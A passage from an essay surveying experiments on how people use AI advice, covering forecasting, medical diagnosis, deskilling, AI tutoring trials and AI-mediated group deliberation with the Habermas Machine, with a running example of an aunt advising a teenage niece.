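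*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten datasets to measure how well people judge when to take an AI's advice, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting false headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time, and people's first answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. People kept their answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but accepted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong.

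At those rates, the dermatologist would override the AI correctly about 10 times and wrongly about 15 times, and score about 75. That is better than she would do alone, but worse than the AI would do alone, and the same as if she tossed a coin over every disagreement. She has some ability to tell good advice from bad, since she rejects wrong advice more often than right advice. Her main problem is that she sticks to her own answer too often. If she still kept 80% of her right answers, she would have to accept more than 56% of the AI's correct advice to score higher than the AI.

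### Better than people, worse than the best

Most experiments have produced a similar result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

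| Type of experiment | People with AI, compared with the better of the two (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with a study in which the AI was 73% accurate on two tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help. They spotted fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy alone and 69% with help, which was still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People also had the final say in over 95% of the systems, which helps when the person is better at the task than the AI and hurts otherwise.

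If that explanation is right, better AI will make complementarity harder to achieve. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked at newer experiments, all with generative AI. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the results, and the analysis included 420 papers by late October 2026. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. That shortfall is larger than the earlier one, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown.

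These figures are rough. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people alone, so 0.53 may be too high. The researchers also checked only about 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They accepted only peer-reviewed studies, so many of the models were probably well behind the best ones of late 2026.

In the newer analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this finding was exploratory. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance. In most of the others, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Splitting the task seems more promising for problems that involve values. A parole board, for example, could use a formula only to estimate the risk of reoffending.

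### Learning when to trust the advice

People in these experiments also had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included any such feedback.

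Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations and feedback, people using AI did 0.30 standard deviations better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, though this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no benefit. With explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 worse, possibly because an explanation makes any answer more convincing, and people learn which explanations to believe only by seeing some turn out to be wrong. But no study had randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the difference could have other causes.

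The dermatologist can learn from the biopsy whether she should have followed the AI's advice, but the aunt of the 15-year-old who wants to leave home has no such check. If people need feedback to use an adviser well, they will use one worst on problems like the aunt's, which call for wisdom.

### Forecasters

Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, and several teams have tested language models on forecasting. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as how many refugees and migrants would cross the Mediterranean to Europe in December 2023. Some could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

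People with the careful assistant had 24% less error than the control group. People with the deliberately biased assistant had 28% less, and the difference between the two assistants was not significant. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected these results. Without it, the reductions were 41% with the careful assistant and 29% with the biased one.

The assistants, even the biased one, may have helped largely by supplying a number of roughly the right size. Most participants probably had little idea of the level of the Dow Jones Transportation Average, another of the six quantities. When the researchers asked the biased assistant for its own forecast, it gave a number 13% too high, which is still much better than a wild guess. On migration, its forecast was almost six times the true number, and the people who used it did hardly better than the control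 group. A forecast improved in this way is useful, but it doesn't show that anyone reasoned better.

GPT-4 Turbo is now a very old model, and the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute admits its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

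Live contests avoid that problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant. They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals each still outscored every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

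Most people forecast much worse than these professionals, so if they override one of the best systems, they will usually make its forecast worse. They could still contribute by forecasting independently. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes research using models from the GPT-4 period, in which averaging human and AI forecasts worked better than asking the AI to combine them.

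Averaging forecasts helps when people and AI make different mistakes. Suppose a person gives two events chances of 60% and 80%, an AI gives them 80% and 60%, and both events happen. The person and the AI each have an average Brier score of 0.10. The average of their forecasts is 70% for each event, which scores 0.09, slightly better than either. But if the AI had given both events an 80% chance, it would have scored 0.04 alone, and averaging would have made its forecasts worse.

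Decisions often need conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen under each option. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. The aunt would like to know how likely her niece is to finish school if the girl moves in with her grandmother, and how likely if she stays at home. The girl will do only one of these, so nobody can check both forecasts.

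### Doctors

A trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, shows that even an accurate adviser may help very little. They randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using their usual reference sources, either alone or with GPT-4 as well. Graders scored the doctors' final diagnoses, their reasons for and against each possible diagnosis, and their next steps.

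Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it could have done much better by copying its answers. This is a stronger result than MYCIN's, because the researchers compared doctors with and without the advice. But it doesn't follow that doctors should copy the answers on a ward, because here, as in the MYCIN test, someone had already examined the patients and decided what to write down.

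### Advice and "I don't know"

The dermatologist in the example trusts the AI too little. People can also trust it too much, especially when they have no answer of their own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 3,132 people. Participants were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know. Some could also ask an AI, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that its answers were almost always wrong.

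In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those with AI declined only 6%. The AI had sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with answers it had written earlier. This time, participants without AI declined 44% of the questions, and those with AI declined 3%.

The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In one experiment, people reported how confident they were after every answer. In another, they weren't asked about their confidence, in case the question encouraged guessing, and they saw a reminder of the payments each time. In the last, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it now often does in search engines.

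| Experiment | Payments | Declined: no AI | Declined: AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| With reminders of payments | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| With automatic advice | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payments, people with AI answered correctly about a third as often as people without it. Some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out, because just replacing "I don't know" with wrong answers would not have reduced the number of correct ones.

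People were more confident with AI, although they were right less often. Without AI or payments, their average confidence was 30 out of 100 and they were right 28% of the time, so the two closely matched. With AI but no payments, their average confidence was 76 and they were right 10% of the time. With payments, AI nearly doubled confidence, from 38 to 74.

### What the choice of questions allows

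The fall in accuracy does not show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers looked for details too minor for people to have written much about online and used a fairly weak model, Step 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 and two other stronger models were often right on five of the six questions. Correct advice would have made the people who followed it more accurate.

Wrong advice lets researchers distinguish following an AI from benefiting from it. When an adviser is reliable, people should say "I don't know" less often after consulting it, and researchers can't easily tell whether they thought about the answer or just accepted it. Here, people accepted bad answers and felt sure of them. Shaw and Nave found a similar result when they secretly varied whether the AI was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, according to Marcoccia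 and colleagues.

Because the tool was unreliable, Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the result can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know how unreliable it was, and many had probably had good answers from other models, so trusting this one may have been reasonable. The experiments had no group who could consult a mistaken friend or website, so they can't show that people trust AI more than other sources. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the AI is usually right.

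The results still matter for wisdom, because perspectival metacognition includes noticing what you don't know, and here an outside observer could check whether people noticed. If the aunt asks a model why her niece wants to leave home, a fluent answer might similarly make her feel she knows the reason, when she should phone her niece and ask.

### What the payments changed

Payments made people somewhat more careful. When participants could choose whether to ask the AI, payments led them to ask less often, for example 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the experiment with reminders. In all three experiments, participants with access to AI gave more correct answers when they were offered payments. In the last two, payments also led participants to decline to answer more often. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken this effect on declining, but found no evidence that it did.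 Payments and AI seemed to affect declining separately.

But people with AI still answered far too often. Under these rules, leaving a question blank loses nothing, and answering makes money on average only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In the experiment with reminders, people without AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, so they lost only about half a cent per question. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 6 cents per question.

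The payments were tiny, and larger ones might have had more effect. Lindebaum and colleagues predicted that managers who have to justify their decisions would use AI more critically. These experiments give that prediction some support, since people relied on the AI less when they were paid for correct answers. But no one had to give reasons, which might work better or worse than payment.

### Designs that keep people thinking

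Designers have tried to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. Fischer and colleagues describe experiments with three such designs, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues add a fourth that keeps people and AI apart:

| Design | What it changed |
|---|---|
| The AI's explanation comes late, on request, or only after the person has answered | People accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but still accepted some |
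| The system shows evidence for and against a diagnosis and recommends nothing | Doctors' accuracy hardly improved, but they valued the chance to reflect and were more confident |
| The system turns its explanation into a question | People became better at judging whether the explanation was logically valid |
| A person and an AI answer separately, and a second person settles disagreements | Decisions were more accurate than with AI advice in all ten datasets |

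The experiments used different tasks and measures, so these results don't show which design is best.

People who answer before seeing the AI's advice have their own view to compare with it, which probably protects them from some wrong advice. But once they have committed themselves, they may also reject good advice, as the dermatologist did when she turned down two-thirds of the AI's useful corrections. This stubbornness does little harm when the AI is weak, but it loses most of the benefit when the AI is excellent. A hospital might still accept some loss of accuracy to keep its doctors thinking for themselves.

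Showing doctors evidence on both sides made them more confident but not much more accurate. This is disappointing, because it seems close to what a wise adviser would do. Extra confidence can help someone who doubts their good decisions too much, but given the film experiments, it looks more like a warning sign here.

An AI adviser's questions may help most when people are not already asking them. One system turned "The patient has the flu because of a headache" into "If the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the flu?" The question makes it easier to see the gap in the reasoning, which a reader could miss by simply agreeing with the statement.

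Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, added questions, such as whether the patient's age was relevant, to a system that predicts how well treatments for chronic back pain will work. Six spine specialists generally thought the questions would not help them much, because they already considered most of these points or thought them unimportant. They knew, for instance, that an operation 20 years ago may hardly matter, although the system counts any previous surgery against a further operation. They thought the questions could be useful as reminders at the end of a tiring day, and for beginners who might otherwise accept the prediction.

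The interviews were few, and experts may underestimate how much they overlook. When the researchers used a language model to write more varied questions, a few concerned facts that were not in the patient's data, such as haemoglobin levels. Such questions could mislead a doctor, though they might occasionally remind the doctor to order a test.

### Separate answers and a tiebreaker

People do not have to judge an AI's advice if they answer without seeing it. In the procedure that Berger and colleagues tested, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without seeing the AI's answer. On average, this procedure was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice.

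The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, about twice as often as people changed their own minds. But when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who had the AI's advice. Cases that an AI gets wrong seem to be ones that many people get wrong too. For the 100 moles, these rates would give a score of about 79, above the dermatologist's 75 with advice but below the AI's 80.

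The researchers calculated these results from earlier experiments by pairing up people who had worked alone, so they haven't shown how the procedure would work in a real clinic. The procedure also needs a second person in roughly a quarter to a half of cases. It works badly when people can hardly do the task, which is why it did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons on fake hotel reviews. Everyone still judges, without help, every case they see, which may keep them in practice.

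A tiebreaker can't help the aunt much. She and the girl's mother could each write down where they think the girl should live, ask a model for its choice, and let the grandmother decide. But a majority of three wouldn't show that they had found the real problem. Comparing their reasons might help more.

### Better answers and wiser judgement

One tool comes closer to the aunt's kind of problem, because it helps people work out what they want before they decide. Castañeda, Mindel and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision*, describe how it works:

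1. The user describes a decision and what matters in it.
2. A language model suggests eight options, some of which are meant to challenge the user's stated criteria.
3. The user narrows the options down to three.
4. The model suggests criteria that might explain those choices, and the user ranks, removes or redefines them.
5. The user repeats the process with new options until the criteria seem right.

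The aunt might say that safety is all she cares about, then notice that every option she kept would let the girl stay at her school. In a pilot, 11 people used the tool to think about important decisions in their own lives. Some had seen their decision as a choice between two options and were surprised by good ones in between. Some weren't sure whether they were answering the questions to help themselves think or to give the AI enough information. Someone answering only to inform the AI may not reflect much. The pilot didn't measure whether anyone decided better.

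The forecasting trial scored errors, the doctors' trial scored diagnostic reasoning about cases with known answers, and the film experiments measured one element of humility about facts. None of them scored wise reasoning itself. They give fairly good evidence that AI advice improves people's answers on average, at least when the AI is better at the task than they are, but very little evidence about whether it helps people consider other viewpoints or weigh conflicting interests.

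Fischer and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how people decide as well as whether they are right. They propose asking users whether a system helped them compare options or notice their assumptions. Such ratings would be easy to collect, but people who felt 76% sure of their answers when 90% of those answers were wrong might also report that the AI had helped them think.

People's behavior would be better evidence than their self-reports. Researchers could give participants a family dilemma like the aunt's and leave out a crucial fact, such as that the girl is afraid of someone at home. Participants could ask for more information or decide at once. Some would have an AI that recommends a decision, some an AI that only asks questions, and some no AI. The researchers would count how many people in each group asked about the girl's home before deciding. To measure participants'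 own curiosity, they would have to exclude cases in which the AI had suggested the question. Otherwise, an AI that told everyone what to ask would appear to have made them wiser.

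## Whether the benefit remains when the AI is taken away

People who get better answers with an AI haven't necessarily learned anything. Their results depend on their own ability, the AI's ability and how well they use it, and an improvement in any of these can raise their score. Suppose a student solves 80 problems out of 100 with an AI, and a year later solves 90 with a newer one. She may have learned a lot, or the newer AI may be better.

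To find out whether the benefit remains, researchers have to give students a supervised test on new problems without the AI and compare them with similar students who never had it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying later scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than students who couldn't. But they were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, so some of that gain may not be learning. Access to AI raised students' scores without changing their own estimates of how much they knew, so asking them can't replace a test.

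### Practice scores and exam scores

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the setting: a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms. In four 90-minute sessions, some students practised maths problems as usual. Others had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that would give them answers, and a third group had a version that gave hints and held back the solution. Then everyone took an exam without AI. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, compares the results:

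| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

If students without AI had averaged 60 marks in the exam, the chatbot group would have averaged about 50. A school that looked only at the practice scores would have ranked the groups wrongly, because the group that did worst in practice did at least as well as any other in the exam.

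Bastani and colleagues think students used the open chatbot as a crutch. The guided tutor mostly prevented the harm, but students who used it learned no more than students who worked alone, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems. Perhaps the hints took them past the hardest steps, which were the ones they needed to practise. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that students who rely on these tools may never build the skills they need to use them well. If she is right, these students would eventually do worse work with AI too, since people who are good at a task seem better at judging when to trust the AI.

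The experiment covered a few sessions in one school with a model that is now very old, so the 17% is weak evidence about AI in education generally.

### Doctors who already had the skill

AI could cause experienced professionals to lose skills, as well as keep students from learning them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four clinics in Poland. They had about 28 years' experience on average. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on for some days and off for others.

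In the three months before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who got used to the AI became less motivated and focused without it.

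But other things changed at the same time. In January 2022 Poland suspended its screening programme, and the clinics used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The two clinics with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

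Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, below the original 28.4%. This is puzzling because randomised trials had found that such AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. Either the doctors had become less careful even when using AI, or the patients and workload had changed enough to lower detection both with and without it. We can't tell which from the study.

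Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The figures are the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
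| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors' combined rate was higher after they stopped using the AI than before they started, but mainly because the three doctors with the lowest rates did few of the last examinations. Almost none of the gain remained once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors. The experienced doctors' rate didn't change significantly at any stage. So the AI left neither the lasting benefit that Pedersen and colleagues had expected nor any detectable harm.

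This is better evidence than the Polish study because the researchers planned the comparison in advance and took the AI away completely, but it isn't conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall to about 23%, not much smaller than the fall in the Polish study. Also, no group worked without AI throughout. The inexperienced doctors did their last examinations well over a year after their first, on average, and would normally have improved in that time, so the AI could have slowed their learning without lowering their scores.

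*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. It is too early to tell whether AI makes doctors worse at finding growths.

### Customer service during outages

Workers can also learn from an AI's suggestions. Tsipursky describes a study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* of 5,172 customer support agents, whose employer gave them an assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. On average they resolved 15% more issues an hour, and the newer and less skilled agents gained most. During outages, agents who had been using the assistant kept part of their improvement, and there were signs that the less experienced ones had picked up their best colleagues' ways of communicating.

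Outages are a fairly good test because technical faults are unlikely to depend on how skilled the workers are. But outages are short, and a worker who remembers this morning's suggestions may have forgotten them in six months. The evidence also comes from only one firm, and Tsipursky calls it suggestive.

To explain why agents would learn from suggestions when students didn't, Tsipursky hypothesizes that an agent who revises a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and soon handles another case, while a student who copies a solution skips the exercise. Agents can also reuse a good reply almost word for word, but the answer to one maths problem doesn't help with the next.

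Tsipursky notes that most commercial evaluations measure only performance with the AI. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a large randomised experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, measured several kinds of quality, which many evaluations don't. Customer service agents with AI worked faster and got better ratings, though just as many customers had to come back for more help. But the researchers left long-run learning and deskilling to later work.

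### Why the 2026 tutoring trials disagree

Four large randomised trials of AI in teaching reported results in 2026, ranging from a clear gain to a clear loss. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers eight weeks of maths lessons in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) covers two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students who were behind in maths used the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues), 15 of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland received an AI assistant for their courses. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed their own AI tools. Two researchers from the Turkish experiment also worked on this trial.

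| Trial | How students used the AI | Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 1,763 students | In pairs, during lessons their teachers had planned | Maths test by an outside company | +0.26 |
| Tennessee, 18 schools | Seldom, during online practice | School district's maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Maryland, 2,379 students | Hardly at all | Course grades | −0.37 within the same course, −0.29 overall |
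| 19 universities, 7,200 students | In many ways, such as coaching, practice and role play | Supervised exams | +0.32 |

Much of the difference probably comes from how much students used the AI. In Sierra Leone, teachers built it into half of their maths lessons, and 69% of students used it for at least the 12 hours requested. In Tennessee, it was one click away and almost everyone tried it, but the median student asked for help in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The Tennessee gains were about the same as students get from Khan Academy without AI, so the AI tutor may have added nothing.

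The studies also differed in how easily students could get answers from the AI. In Sierra Leone, 76% of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions, and 2% gave the solution. Li and colleagues report that most of their instructors required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before they got an answer. In Maryland, the assistant gave direct answers by default. Only two instructors had it in tutoring mode at the end of term (Bartanen, 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*).

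Direct answers from the assistant can't plausibly explain the whole loss in Maryland, because only about 15% of the students ever used it, as Bartanen points out. If the whole loss of 0.29 standard deviations came from those students, they must have lost about 0.29 / 0.15 = 1.9 standard deviations on average, enough to take a typical student almost to the bottom of the class. Perhaps an official AI assistant made students feel free to use other chatbots, or perhaps the two sets of instructors differed by chance, which could easily happen with only 30 of them. Course grades also include homework, so they don't measure only what students can do unaided.

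What the AI replaced may matter as well. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so an AI that explains fractions may add more there than at an American university. But even in Sierra Leone, the students who were already good at maths gained most, and the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of working in pairs in carefully planned lessons. The trial at 19 universities has a similar problem, because its instructors had technical support and put a lot of thought into their courses, some of which might have helped without any AI.

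Unlike the study by Bastani and colleagues, none of the four trials randomly varied how the AI behaved. Oreopoulos and Low also mention a smaller experiment in the same district, in which AI help made students more likely to get the next question right. On a short test a week later, the benefit was small and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Brain recordings and surveys

Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) that recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays, and found differences between those who wrote with AI and those who wrote alone. One would expect these differences if the AI was doing part of the work. They don't show that anyone's brain works less well afterwards.

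Surveys can include far more people, but they usually rely on people's own accounts of how hard they think. If heavy users of AI think less critically, AI may be the cause, or people who dislike thinking hard may use AI more.

### From mathematics to wisdom

All these experiments tested skills with a clear measure of success. Maths problems have answers, a polyp is either there or not, and customers can say whether they are satisfied. The aunt advising a 15-year-old about leaving home has no such measure, so we can infer almost nothing about her from the size of the effects.

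The pattern may carry over better. Students who could get answers from the AI learned less, while those who had to do some of the work themselves were not harmed and sometimes benefited. If people learn practical wisdom by exercising it, as Aristotle thought, an aunt who asks the AI only for verdicts would probably learn little from them. She would also notice the loss later than a student would, because a student gets exam results.

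The customer service study gives some reason to hope that the benefit remains. The aunt can't reuse advice about her niece word for word with the next person, but if an AI keeps asking her whose side of the story she hasn't heard, she may start asking this herself. The diary experiments by Grossmann and colleagues suggest the same. They came closer to measuring wisdom than any of these AI trials did, but their program only supplied prompts.

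### A trial of wisdom without the AI

To test this directly, researchers could extend the social-work trial outlined above, which would compare people working without AI, with an AI that recommends decisions and with one that only asks questions. They could include others who often have to give advice, such as new managers, and add a fourth group with a printed page of questions, such as "What don't you know yet?" The trial would then go like this:

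1. Before anyone gets a tool, participants talk through several dilemmas aloud in a supervised room without devices. They also take a phone call from an actor playing a teenager who wants to leave home. The actor mentions being afraid of someone there only if the participant asks about home.
2. For a year, participants use their tool on real problems from their work.
3. The researchers take the tools away. A week later, participants face new dilemmas and a new call, including some about subjects they haven't practised, such as money or illness.
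4. Six months later, they do this again with fresh cases.

Raters would score humility, attention to other viewpoints and concern for everyone affected, without knowing which group a participant was in or whether a recording came from before or after. Unlike the rated answers, the calls would require participants to ask the right question while a frightened teenager was on the line.

The trial would have to be large. The difference between groups in the second diary experiment was an *r* of .08. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, researchers would need about 600 people per group, or 2,400 in all, before allowing for dropouts. They also couldn't stop participants from using ordinary chatbots at home, so they would have to record that use. The trial would therefore measure what each tool adds to the AI people already have.

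The comparison with the printed page matters most for interpreting the result. If the people whose AI asked questions did better in the final calls than those with no tool, but no better than those with the page, a reminder to ask questions was enough. If they also did better than those with the page, and still did six months later, the AI itself probably made them a little wiser.

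## Whether groups deliberate better with AI

A family, jury or town council has to reach a decision its members can live with, and giving each member a better adviser doesn't guarantee that they will. If the mother and aunt of the 15-year-old who wants to leave home each prepare with a language model, they may just arrive with better arguments for what they already thought. Researchers have therefore tried using AI to mediate between people who disagree and to prepare people before they talk to each other.

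### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind built the best-known AI mediator and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who held that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in 2024, describe how it works. Like a mediator who sees each side privately, the Habermas Machine deals with each participant separately, and the participants never talk to each other. A group of about five people spends around 15 minutes on each question:

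1. Each person writes a short private opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on the opinion that person wrote.
4. The system uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election. It repeats this process to produce a few winning drafts.
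5. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and a real election picks one.
6. Each person writes a criticism of the winner. The system then goes through the same steps again, using the criticisms as well as the opinions.
7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Argument mapping also structures a dispute, but here people only have to write ordinary paragraphs. The researchers trained the first model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on earlier participants' rankings of statements. Both models were versions of Chinchilla, which was already old in 2024. They still did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given instructions but no special training. Today's best models might not need that training.

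### An election with three statements

Suppose the girl's mother, aunt and grandmother use the system to decide where she should live until the end of term. With three drafts instead of 16, the predicted rankings might be:

| Draft | Mother | Aunt | Grandmother |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: She stays at home, and we all help to calm the quarrels | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B: She lives with her grandmother on school days and goes home at weekends | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
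| C: She decides for herself | 3rd | 1st | 3rd |

The system compares the drafts in pairs. B beats A by two to one, because the aunt and grandmother prefer it. B also beats C by two to one, so B wins. Counting only first choices would have produced a three-way tie.

Sometimes the group's preferences form a cycle, in which draft A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The system resolves this with the Schulze method, which, when there are three drafts, disregards the narrowest majority. The method also stops similar drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful because a language model can easily write many versions of the same draft.

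Each person's ranking has equal weight, but the rankings are the model's guesses. Suppose the aunt expresses herself badly, and the model wrongly predicts that she prefers A to B. A now beats B by two to one and wins the simulated election. A later assessment by many of the same researchers, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), warns that models may misread people who write in non-standard English. It suggests showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them. Participants then hold a real vote, which gives some protection, but they can only vote for drafts that got through the simulated election.

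### What happened in the UK experiments

More than 5,000 people in the UK took part in the experiments, which produced these main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Machine's statement against a human mediator's | Participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
| Revised statement against the first one | Participants preferred the revised one 64% to 68% of the time |
| Agreement within groups | Rose by about 8 points |
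| Groups all on the same side | Rose from 23% to 39% in one experiment |
| Weight of minority opinions, where minorities averaged 29% of the group | 0.29 in first statements, 0.36 in revised ones |

The human mediators were ordinary participants, one chosen at random in each of 75 groups. They had some training and could earn a generous bonus, but they weren't professionals and couldn't revise their statements after hearing criticism. The result therefore shows that the machine writes better statements than a briefly trained amateur. It also wrote them in seconds, while people took several minutes.

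The agreement score is the percentage of the group on one side minus the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. One person changing sides can add 40 points, so an average rise of 8 points is equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five groups.

That change is small, but it didn't happen in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, so something about the mediation seems to have helped. The AI may not have been the cause, because groups also converged when they preferred the human mediator's statement, although that finding was exploratory.

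The researchers used another model to place each text on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated how much the minority's opinions had influenced the position of the machine's group statement. The minority's influence matched its share of the group in the first statements and exceeded it in the revised ones. But people's own opinions tended to move toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A statement's position on the scale is also weak evidence of whether it includes the minority's reasons. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer than the human mediators', but no better at including the minority view.

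Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. On five of the nine questions, opinions in different groups tended to move in the same direction. For example, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions about Brexit didn't move. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But unlike in an ordinary citizens' assembly, the participants heard no experts and had no fact-finding stage, so it is hard to tell whether their new opinions were better informed.

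### A thousand people at once

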